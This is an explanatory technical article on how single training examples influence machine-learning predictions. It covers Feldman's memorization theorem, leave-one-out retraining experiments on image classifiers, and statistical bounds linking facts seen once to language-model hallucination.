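# When a single training example drives a high-stakes prediction

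## What it means for a prediction to depend on one training example

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and occasionally one of its predictions depends almost entirely on a single example. In an invented case, a model classifies photographs of skin lesions, and exactly one of the tens of thousands of photographs in its training data shows a certain rare tumour. When a second patient with that tumour comes to the clinic, the model diagnoses it correctly. Without the first patient's photograph, the model would probably have classed the lesion as a harmless mole. Many diseases are rare enough for this to happen. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert et al., 2019) found that 84.5% of the diseases it analysed from the Orphanet database affected fewer than one person in a million.

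Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training data. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as a diagnosis. A model generalizes if it also does well on test data, which developers keep out of training. The weights start at random values and the algorithm processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce models that agree on most cases but not all. A claim that a prediction depends on one example is therefore a claim about many training runs.

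### Influence and memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a definition. Write *S* for the training data, *S*<sup>\\*i*</sup> for the same data without example *i*, *A* for the training algorithm and *h* for the model that comes out of one run. Example *i* has input *x<sub>i</sub>* and label *y<sub>i</sub>*. Its memorization is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

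The first term is the probability that a model trained on the full data gives the example its recorded label. The second is the same probability when the example is left out of the training data. The difference is usually zero or more, and Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the difference exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put any case *z* = (*x*, *y*) in the place of the example itself:

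$$\mathrm{infl}(A,S,i,z)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x)=y]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x)=y]$$

This is the influence of example *i* on the prediction for *z*, and memorization is the special case in which an example influences its own prediction. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) are among the works that call the two quantities cross-influence and self-influence. Feldman counts right answers, while others measure a predicted probability or an error score, but they all compare results from training data with and without the example.

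Suppose a laboratory trains 100 models with the first patient's record and 100 without it. The second patient is diagnosed correctly by 92 of the models trained with the record and 10 of those trained without it. The estimated influence of the record on this prediction is 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. With 100 models in each group, the standard error is about 0.04, so the true value very probably lies between 0.74 and 0.90.

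The laboratory used leave-one-out retraining, which means it retrained the model without one example and compared the results with those from the full training set. This method follows directly from the definition but takes a lot of compute. Feldman and Zhang estimate that computing memorization values for every example in a set of 50,000, even with moderate precision, would take millions of training runs. Influence functions, which approximate the effect with calculus, exist largely to avoid this retraining.

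Influence can also be negative. If the first patient's record had the wrong diagnosis, models trained with it would misdiagnose the second patient more often than models trained without it.

### Why one pair of models cannot show it

An auditor who trains one model with the record and one without cannot tell from that pair whether the diagnosis depends on the record, because the two models can disagree even when the record has no influence. In the invented example, the model trained with the record would be right and the other wrong in about 83% of such pairs (0.92 × 0.90). But suppose half of all models get a borderline lesion right, whether or not the record is in the data. The record's influence on that case is zero, yet a quarter of pairs would still show the same pattern.

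Most single training examples have effects small enough to be hidden by the variation between training runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, retrained image classifiers repeatedly with and without individual images, on training sets of only 150 and 500 images. The variation between runs was often larger than the average effect of removing an image. Pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect were rare, but appeared across experiments. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy", because removing an example slightly shifts the whole distribution of possible models, and detecting the shift takes many runs. They also found examples whose removal changes the spread of a model's outputs but hardly moves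 the average, so comparing averages would miss this kind of dependence.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, removes the ordinary noise, but training magnifies any small difference that remains. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights with identical batches, and altered as little as one weight. The networks reliably diverged when the change came early in training, but not when it came later. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), multiplying one weight by 1.001 led to 5.14% disagreement between two fully trained networks, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Removing a training example is also a small early disturbance, so even with a fixed seed it will probably change some predictions, whatever the example contained.

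*Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) compares pairs of models trained with the same seed. One model, trained on census data to predict income, put a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a college degree in the higher bracket with 0.87 confidence. A second model, trained without the record of a 39-year-old service worker with an 11th-grade education, put her in the lower bracket. In all, 603 predictions changed, and nothing obvious connects the two people. Removing his record did reverse her result under that seed, and she could fairly call the result arbitrary. But this doesn't show that his record influences her prediction on average across seeds.

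### Singletons and the long tail

Feldman's explanation for the large influences that remain after averaging starts with the make-up of the data. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, groups of cases similar enough that learning the label of one helps to predict the others. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, and then by angle and background. The groups need not match any category a person would name, because they depend on how the algorithm represents its inputs. A singleton is the only example from its subpopulation in the training data. If its label can't be predicted well from the rest of the data, a model can fit it only by memorizing it.

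Data have a long tail when many kinds of case are each rare but together make up a sizeable share. Feldman proved, for a simplified model of such data, that an algorithm loses accuracy if it fails to fit its singletons, the examples that are the only one of their kind in the training set. A single example isn't enough to tell whether more of its kind will appear. A rare tumour may belong to a group that doctors will see again, in which case memorizing it helps with later cases, or it may never recur. An experiment with rare digits in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) fits this idea. Across 100 models, each trained on a random 80% of the data, all the highly memorized examples occurred exactly once in the full training set.

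The "sizeable share" condition needs checking, because a long list of rare diseases may cover few patients. According to *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, diseases that affect at most one person in a million make up 84% of the rare diseases studied but account for under 1% of the country's rare-disease patients. However, unusual presentations of common diseases form subpopulations just as rare diseases do.

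### What influence is not

An example's influence can't be reliably inferred from the fact that it is an outlier, that models fit it badly, that a model reproduces it, or that it resembles the case at hand. People often rely on these properties, which are easier to observe than influence. The invented figures below, for four photographs in the skin-lesion data, help to show where each inference fails.

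| Training photograph | Recorded label predicted, runs with it | Recorded label predicted, runs without it | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mole | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 0.00 |
| Typical-looking mole, wrongly labelled melanoma | 95 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.92 |
| One of two near-duplicates of an unusual lesion | 98 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 0.02 |
| Blurred photograph that models cannot fit | 11 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.01 |

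An outlier lies far from the other examples, while an influential example is one whose removal changes the model. *Influential Instances*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with the incomes of ten people stopped in the street. If the richest earned ten times more, the mean would jump but the median would not change, so the same outlier can affect one statistic and not another. An example can also be influential without being an outlier. The mislabelled mole looks like every other mole, so a search for odd photographs would miss it, yet models memorize its label. In Feldman and Zhang's image data, the examples with memorization near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled, and some of those near 0 were clearly typical.

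An example has a **high loss** when the model's output fits its label badly, and training tries to lower that loss. After training, the typical mole and the mislabelled one both have low loss, so loss does not separate them. The blurred photograph keeps a high loss but has almost no memorization, because adding it to the training data barely helps the model fit it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in text. Memorization peaked at documents of medium difficulty and was low for the hardest, which models could not learn well even when the training data included them. Difficulty may still be a useful hint. Usynin and colleagues accept that difficult examples often have high memorization, but they warn against using difficulty as a measure of it.

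**Word-for-word reproduction.** A model that generates text sometimes repeats a passage from its training data verbatim. Repetition in the data encourages this but lowers the influence of each copy. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates in the data of Zhang and colleagues, memorization fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), whereas earlier work had found that reproduction rose with the number of copies. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise describes the texts that language models reproduce as neither long-tail nor noisy. A model can also memorize an example without reproducing it. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) found this with isolated images in diffusion models, which generate images out of noise. Images added to the training set began to appear among 100,000 generated samples only when the set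 held about eight copies.

The near-duplicate in the table has low memorization for the same reason. A model trained without one of the photographs can still learn the label from the other. Removing both might change the prediction completely, so the prediction may depend on the pair even though each photograph has a low score.

The most consequential mistake is to confuse dependence with resemblance, because any clinic can look up the training cases most like its patient. That search always returns something. For a typical mole it returns hundreds of close matches, and the prediction doesn't depend on any one of them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in news stories written from templates, where a test story closely resembled many training stories and the influence was split among them. Strong influence, however, usually does come with resemblance. Feldman and Zhang report that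 influence values above 0.4 almost always belonged to near-duplicates or to photographs from one series, which they regard as artifacts of how the data was collected. If one of two near-identical photographs was in the training data and the other in the test data, the first could strongly influence the prediction for the second, and a correct prediction would be little evidence of how the model performs on new patients. Resemblance is therefore a good reason to suspect influence, but confirming it still requires checking what happens to the prediction when the training example is removed.

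### High stakes and three separate questions

A prediction is high-stakes when someone acts on it and a mistake would seriously harm a person. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* discusses credit decisions and police face recognition. An arrest in the United States requires probable cause, and a face match is poor evidence of that if removing one unrelated photograph from the training set would make the match disappear. A diagnosis is also high-stakes because treatment follows from it. The same instability would hardly matter in a music recommender.

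The clinic must first be able to detect that its prediction for the patient with the rare tumour depends on one training example. This is hard because the clinic has only one model, rather than two hundred to compare, and a confident output can look the same whether thousands of records support it or only one.

An influence of 0.82 does not show whether the diagnosis is reliable. Models trained with the first patient's record do well on the second patient because the first patient's label was right and the two tumours are alike. If someone had entered the wrong diagnosis for the first patient, the dependence could have been just as strong, and the second patient would have received the wrong treatment.

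The model may also reveal the first patient's record. *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* (Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can memorize a name or other identifying detail that occurs in a single training example, and that this is more likely when the detail is an instance of a rare concept. An attacker can also use membership inference to decide from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data, and this doesn't require a second patient with the same tumour. The first patient can be harmed even without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records shifts the predictions for that patient's future records, including those made after the patient's health has changed, so a person who contributed data may later receive a wrong diagnosis because of it.

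## Mathematical results on why accurate models rely on examples seen once

Neural networks often fit 95–100% of their training labels but get only 50–80% of test cases right, which textbook theory treats as overfitting. The most accurate image classifiers fit almost all of their odd or mislabelled training examples. According to textbook theory, a good training method should leave some of these unfitted, because a model has to become more complex to accommodate each one. Feldman used a theorem about data that contain many rare kinds of case to explain why the most accurate models fit them anyway. Later work extended the idea to the irrelevant details of training examples, and a parallel result concerns the factual errors of language models.

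### A stripped-down model of learning

The theorem assumes an artificial world with *N* kinds of case, which represent the subpopulations. A case has no features apart from its kind, and all cases of the same kind have the same correct label. The learning algorithm receives *n* labelled examples, drawn independently from one distribution. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a new case from that distribution.

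Some kinds are common and others rare. The algorithm knows at most the overall shape of the distribution, for instance that a few kinds are very common and thousands are very rare, but not which kinds are which. Formally, each kind gets a number drawn independently from a list π, and its frequency is that number divided by the total for all kinds. The labels are drawn independently of the frequencies. They may follow a pattern, but the theorem matters most when they don't and the algorithm therefore cannot guess a kind's label before it has received an example of that kind.

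Feldman averages the error over all these draws. Write opt for the lowest average error that any algorithm can reach. It is above zero because some kinds never turn up in the training data, and the algorithm can only guess their labels. For any algorithm *A*, the theorem gives

$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbf{E}\,[\text{number of singletons that }A\text{ does not fit}]$$

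The price of each unfitted singleton is

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbf{E}_{\alpha}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbf{E}_{\alpha}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among *n* examples with probability *n*α(1−α)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The denominator averages this probability over all kinds, leaving out the factor *n*, which cancels. The numerator does the same but weights each kind by its frequency. The ratio is therefore the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once. In plain terms, τ<sub>1</sub> is the share of future cases that a singleton can be expected to represent.

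The proof relies on labels and frequencies being independent, so whether an algorithm mislabels a kind is unrelated to how common that kind is. Each mislabelled singleton therefore adds its expected frequency, τ<sub>1</sub>, to the expected error without reducing the error on any other kind. The best algorithm reproduces every recorded label and gives each unseen kind its most likely label, which it can do without knowing π. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on. Mistakes on those kinds also reduce accuracy, but a model that loses one of two copies can still learn the label from the other, so accuracy on them doesn't depend on a single example.

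### The price in numbers

Feldman gives the example of a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and *n* = 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. The coefficient τ<sub>1</sub> is about 0.47/*n*, so fitting one more singleton adds, on average, slightly under half a correct answer per 50,000 new cases.

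That is a tiny gain, but there are thousands of singletons. With ten equally common labels, an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm, which is about 15%. If the algorithm got every singleton wrong, the rounded inputs would give 8 points of extra error (0.17 × 0.47), but guessing among ten labels gets a tenth of them right, which lowers this to about 7. With only two labels, guessing is right half the time, so the extra error falls to 4 points, and the best possible error rate is 8.5%.

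### Why an accurate learner cannot skip the outliers

Some singletons are far more valuable than others. In the Zipf example, the rarest kind has a frequency of 0.09/*n*, about a fifth of the average for singletons. But an algorithm can't tell which ones are more valuable, because each has appeared exactly once.

In another of Feldman's examples, half of all cases belong to kinds with frequency 1/*n*, and the other half to much rarer kinds with frequency 1/*n*². With *n* = 1,000 training examples, this works out roughly as follows.

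| | Useful rare kinds | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Number of kinds | 500 | 500,000 |
| Expected singletons in the training data | 184 | 500 |
| Correct answers gained by fitting one, per million new cases | 1,000 | 1 |

Anyone who knew the frequencies could ignore all 500 outliers and lose only 0.05% in accuracy. The algorithm, however, cannot distinguish the 684 singletons by frequency, because they all look equally rare. Slightly more than a quarter of them are useful, so each has an expected frequency of about 0.27/*n*. Skipping all of them would lower accuracy by up to 18%. Fitting an outlier carries no penalty in this model, so the best policy is to fit all 684, although most will never help with a later case.

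The argument holds only if some kinds of example have frequencies near 1/*n*. Feldman also proved that if none do, ignoring singletons adds negligible error, however many there are. In a set of 50,000 records, a disease seen once is worth memorizing if it accounts for one in 50,000 of the clinic's cases, but not if it accounts for one in ten billion. More data does not necessarily end the reliance on singletons. With 5 million records, the first disease would appear about a hundred times, but diseases a hundred times rarer would now appear about once.

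It is also an assumption that the two groups cannot be told apart. In medicine, prevalence studies give outside information about how common a disease is, and a developer could use them to decide which records a model can do without. They are less help with an unusual presentation of a common disease, because probably nobody has measured how often that presentation occurs.

### Wrong labels

Labels are sometimes wrong, and a singleton's label can't be checked against other examples of its kind. Feldman accounts for this by multiplying the expected error added by not fitting a singleton by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If a recorded diagnosis is right with probability 0.90 and the best alternative has probability 0.05, the margin is 0.85, and the added error in the Zipf example falls from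 0.47/*n* to 0.40/*n*. Because this is still positive, the most accurate policy is to fit every such singleton, including the one in ten whose label is wrong.

This policy is right on average, but it means that even the best available algorithm passes some wrong diagnoses on to later patients. Fitting a wrong label has no benefit, and may do harm, when the example belongs to a well-populated group. A typical mole mislabelled "melanoma", for example, sits among hundreds of correctly labelled moles, from which an algorithm can infer the right label. Networks often fit such labels anyway. Feldman suggests this is because the errors in most benchmark data are few and fall mainly on atypical examples, so developers have tuned their methods to memorize labels aggressively.

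### Photographs that never repeat

In the simplified mathematical model, the same case can occur twice, but two photographs are never identical, so a trained model's answer for one exact training photograph has almost no effect on its test error. A programmer could add a rule that gives the wrong answer for only the exact training photographs without changing the model's performance on new patients.

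Fitting a photograph in the training set matters only if the model's prediction for it carries over to other members of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling and measures it with a number λ<sub>1</sub> between 0 and 1. When λ<sub>1</sub> is 1, the model's predictions for the singleton and for a random member of its subpopulation have the same distribution, and the theorem holds unchanged. When λ<sub>1</sub> is lower, the error added by each unfitted singleton falls to λ<sub>1</sub>τ<sub>1</sub>.

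A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has full coupling if every subpopulation forms a tight cluster far from the others. Feldman proved that coupling is also strong for certain linear classifiers, which separate classes with flat boundaries, when the data have many more dimensions than examples and the subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. No such proof exists for deep networks. Their last layers behave somewhat like both kinds of classifier, which makes coupling likely, and Feldman and Zhang later tested for it by retraining.

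### From fitting to memorizing

The theorem is about fitting the training examples. Fitting an example requires memorizing it only when the rest of the data are not enough to predict its label, because memorization is defined as the amount by which training on an example lowers the probability that the model mislabels it.

Averaging this relation over a whole training set gives a useful identity:

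$$\text{average memorization}=\text{test error}-\text{training error}$$

The identity holds because an example left out of training is a test case for the resulting model. (Strictly, the test error is for models trained on one fewer example, but this rarely matters.) A network with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy therefore has an average memorization of 0.20. In a set of 50,000 examples, this could mean 10,000 completely memorized labels or 20,000 half-memorized ones, and the identity doesn't show which examples they are.

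The gap also doesn't indicate whether the memorization was worthwhile. Feldman cites an experiment in which other researchers assigned completely random labels to the photographs in ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. A standard network still reached a training error of 9%, but its test error was 99.9%. Its average memorization was about 0.91, and none of it helped with new photographs.

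### When a model can infer the label without the example

The premise most open to doubt today is that the algorithm cannot guess a singleton's label. Developers often start from a model pretrained on a large, more general dataset. Such a model may place a rare tumour close to other malignant ones and classify it as malignant without any record of that tumour type.

Feldman's formulas account for how well the other data predict a singleton's label. For an algorithm that cannot memorize at all, the loss from each singleton is τ<sub>1</sub> times the uncertainty about its label, defined as one minus the probability of the most likely label given all the other data. With ten labels and no pattern, the uncertainty is 0.9 and the total loss in the Zipf example is about 7%. If pretraining made the right label 95% probable, the uncertainty would be 0.05 and the total loss about 0.4%. Memorizing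 would then have almost no benefit, even though the data would contain as many singletons as before.

How far this applies depends on what the model has to predict. Shared structure may be enough to recognize that a lesion is dangerous, but it is less likely to reveal the tumour's name or the drug it responds to if nothing else in the data bears on them. Limits on computation also matter, because a pattern that would determine the label doesn't help if the training algorithm can't find it. Pretraining may only move the dependence elsewhere, because the pretraining data has its own long tail and the decisive example may be a single photograph in it.

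The theorem implies that if rare kinds make up a sizeable share of cases, and the rest of the data don't determine their labels, any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy must memorize many singletons. In that case, limiting memorization, whether by compressing the model or by using differential privacy, lowers accuracy, and the loss is larger for less common groups.

### Memorizing details that do not matter

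Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that, for some tasks, every algorithm with near-optimal accuracy must store almost everything about many of the examples it sees only once, including details irrelevant to the task. This is a stronger result than showing that an algorithm must memorize labels, since a memorized label may reveal little about a patient.

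One of the tasks is to sort strings of *d* binary digits into clusters. Each cluster fixes the digits at certain positions, and the rest are random. Suppose each string has 1,000 digits and a cluster fixes 100 of them. With five examples from the cluster, an algorithm can keep only the positions where all five agree, which are the 100 fixed ones and about 56 that match by chance. With two examples, about 450 match by chance. With one example, the algorithm can't distinguish the 100 fixed digits from the 900 random ones, so it has to keep nearly all 1,000 to recognize the next member of the cluster.

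Brown and colleagues measure memorization as how much information a model gives about its training data to someone who already knows the true distribution exactly, so the measure counts only information specific to that data set. In their tasks, any near-optimal model reveals an amount proportional to *nd*, the size of the whole training set in bits. With enough examples per cluster, a much smaller model would be enough. For a second task, a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a text, they prove that the model must contain essentially complete copies of a large subset of the examples. For the cluster task, this stronger claim rests on a conjecture.

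The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, so knowing which positions matter in one cluster doesn't help identify those that matter in another. This is a considerable simplification for photographs or text. A network already trained on millions of photographs has some basis for treating a ruler next to a lesion as irrelevant, even if it has only one picture of the tumour. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the result to hold without independence, as long as useful details remain hard to distinguish from useless ones. A follow-up, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), also concludes that memorization is necessary in high-dimensional binary problems with a single relevant example.

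An attacker cannot always extract the information stored in a model. To test whether extraction was possible, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers, including neural networks, on artificial data from the cluster task and tried to reconstruct the singletons with access only to the classifiers' outputs. Simple attacks, such as searching for an input to which the classifier gives a very high class probability, were extremely successful. This matters for patients with rare conditions because storing unusual records matters most for a model's accuracy, and those records are the easiest to connect with a person.

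### What singletons reveal about missing facts

Singletons can also be used to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The reasoning resembles leave-one-out retraining. If one observation is set aside, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when it was a singleton, so the share of singletons is the share of observations that would have been new. In the Zipf example, 17% of the training examples are singletons, so about 17% of new cases belong to unseen kinds. Guessing among ten labels is wrong for nine-tenths of those cases, which gives the unavoidable error of 15%.

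*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies the estimate to language models' hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. It covers calibrated models and arbitrary facts that no rule could predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. Here, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur on average with that probability in the text source its training data came from.

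Suppose that 20% of the statements in this source are facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model then devotes about 20% of its own output to statements it has not encountered. It has no way to tell true ones from false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that output is false. Kalai and Vempala call the share of facts seen exactly once the monofact rate. With probability of at least 99% over the training data,

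$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{monofact rate}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The bound assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the training data contain no errors, that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Errors in real training data would probably only add to hallucinations. The last assumption is more questionable because some people, for example, eat the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala note that a model could learn such habits and hallucinate less. They also see no statistical reason for errors about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that typically appear more than once.

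Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number *N* of training examples. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any model trained on this data satisfies

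$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here δ measures miscalibration, and *W* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest number, if questions differ). A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, because the last term is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model with an error rate of about sr exists, so the bound can't be much improved for large data sets.

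### A common misreading of the singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their result with birthdays. They write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models (those that have had only pretraining) should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem does not imply that the facts a model gets wrong are the same ones that appeared once, or that a model gets wrong every fact it has seen only once.

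A collection of ten statements about birthdays might include five that give Einstein's, three that give Marie Curie's, and one for each of two local councillors. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. A model could memorize all four birthdays and answer every question about these people correctly. Its unavoidable errors would be on questions about people the collection never mentions. The 20% singleton rate is an estimate of the share of future questions that will be about such people, though a crude one because the sample is so small.

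The rate is also a share of statements rather than people. Two of the four people appear only once, but they account for a fifth of the statements. The estimate also assumes that the statements are independent samples. If a developer removed all duplicates, every birthday would appear once and the rate would be 100%, even though the missing facts would be the same.

A real model may fail to recall a fact that it has seen once, for instance because it has too little capacity. When it does recall the fact, its answer probably depends on a single document. Without that document, the model could only guess the councillor's birthday from 365 equally likely dates.

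### Tests and refinements

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence by looking only at the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They changed how often facts repeated to vary the monofact rate from 0% to 100%. As it increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A slope below one is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Language models fine-tuned on short biographies also hallucinated more as the monofact rate rose. When Miao and Kearns tried to turn the bound into an exact formula, the coefficients varied widely between models and data sets, so they treat the relationship as qualitative. A developer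 could not use it to calculate a model's error rate from the number of facts seen once.

In the same study, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The repetition made the models overconfident about some known facts, which left less probability for invented ones. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations.

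Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it places on statements outside its training data. If facts are sparse and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, almost any model that innovates also hallucinates. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on one, that one is almost certainly false. The bound on hallucination does not depend on the amount of training data, so more data can help only by reducing the need to innovate. In a small test with models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the innovation rate closely tracked the share of generated texts that human and AI judges rejected as not being reviews.

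The assumption that unseen statements are equally plausible rules out discovery as well as reliable inference. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replaced this assumption with a frontier of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If half the statements on the frontier are true, a model that draws from it makes one discovery for every hallucination. They fine-tuned two language models to propose chemical formulas, varying the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The models with more such examples found more materials that entered a public database after the training data ended. In a test on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, hallucinations also increased.

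Repeated training weakened the link. After three or five passes through the data, calibration worsened as the monofact rate rose, while the rate of discovery stayed roughly flat. The chemistry experiment raises the same issue as pretraining does for Feldman's theorem. When shared structure lets a model infer things it has not seen, a count of singletons no longer measures only what the model cannot know, and some of its new answers will be right.

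### Letting a model abstain

None of these results makes false answers inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system is badly calibrated as a model of text, so δ is large and the bound is trivial. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but later stages of training need not. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less so afterwards.

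Current tests give developers little reason to train models to abstain. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. When abstaining scores zero, a random guess at a birthday does better, with an expected score of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The random birthday guess would then score about −9 on average.

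Such a threshold would suit a clinic, where a wrong diagnosis usually does more harm than a referral to a specialist. It would reduce errors about diseases absent from the training data. But a model that had memorized its only record of a rare tumour could be confident enough to pass the threshold, and its diagnosis would still depend on that record being correct.

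## Retraining experiments that measure the effect of single examples

If accurate models depend on examples that appear only once in their training data, training without one of those examples should cause errors on particular test cases. Feldman's theorem is about an artificial world, so it can't show that this happens in real networks. Feldman and Zhang tested whether it does in 2020 by training thousands of image classifiers, and other researchers have since applied the same idea to text.

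### One set of models for every example

Leave-one-out retraining needs on the order of 1/σ² runs per example to estimate influence with a standard deviation of σ, or about *n*/σ² runs for *n* examples. For 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, this is 5 million runs. The estimates would still be crude, because an influence of 0.2 would be only two standard deviations from zero.

Feldman and Zhang made the problem manageable by leaving out many examples at once:

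1. Draw *t* random subsets of the training data, each with *m* of the *n* examples. They chose *m* = 0.7*n*.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each training example *i*, separate the models trained with it from those trained without it.
4. Compare how often the models with *i* and the models without *i* predict the label of a case *z* = (*x*, *y*) correctly.

The estimated influence is the difference between the two frequencies:

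$$\widehat{\mathrm{infl}}_m(i,z)=\Pr_{k}[h_k(x)=y\mid i\in I_k]-\Pr_{k}[h_k(x)=y\mid i\notin I_k]$$

Here *I<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th subset and *h<sub>k</sub>* is the model trained on it. If *z* is the training example itself, the formula gives its memorization.

Of 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on any given example and 1,200 are not. Every model contributes to the estimate for every example, so the number of runs no longer grows with *n*. The models also differ in which other examples they were trained on, but these differences are random and average out.

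The expected squared error of an estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2},\qquad p=\min\left(\frac{m}{n},\,1-\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

For 4,000 models and *p* = 0.3, the first two terms are 0.00083 and 0.00036 and the last is negligible, so the square root of the sum is about 0.035. For the 2,000 models that Feldman and Zhang trained on ImageNet, the bound is 0.049. These bounds are conservative because the proof uses only half of the models for each frequency and includes a margin for unlucky draws. Feldman and Zhang used all the models for both frequencies, which lowers the standard error to at most about 0.017 for 4,000 models and 0.024 for 2,000.

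The method still requires a lot of computing time. Based on the reported training times, the 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, took about 16,000 hours to train on one graphics processor. The ImageNet models took about 100,000 hours on a machine with eight of them.

### Test images that depend on one training image

Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. A pair counted if the training image had a memorization of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They also included MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as an easy dataset for comparison.

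| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images affected | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Affected by one training image only | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

In ImageNet, 89% of the affected test images had a single training image above the threshold. The long-tail explanation predicts this pattern. The low numbers for MNIST also fit the explanation, because digits vary little and each has many examples.

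They then trained 100 new models on the full CIFAR-100 training set and 100 with the training images from the pairs removed. Removing the images lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The removed images therefore improved accuracy almost entirely on those test images.

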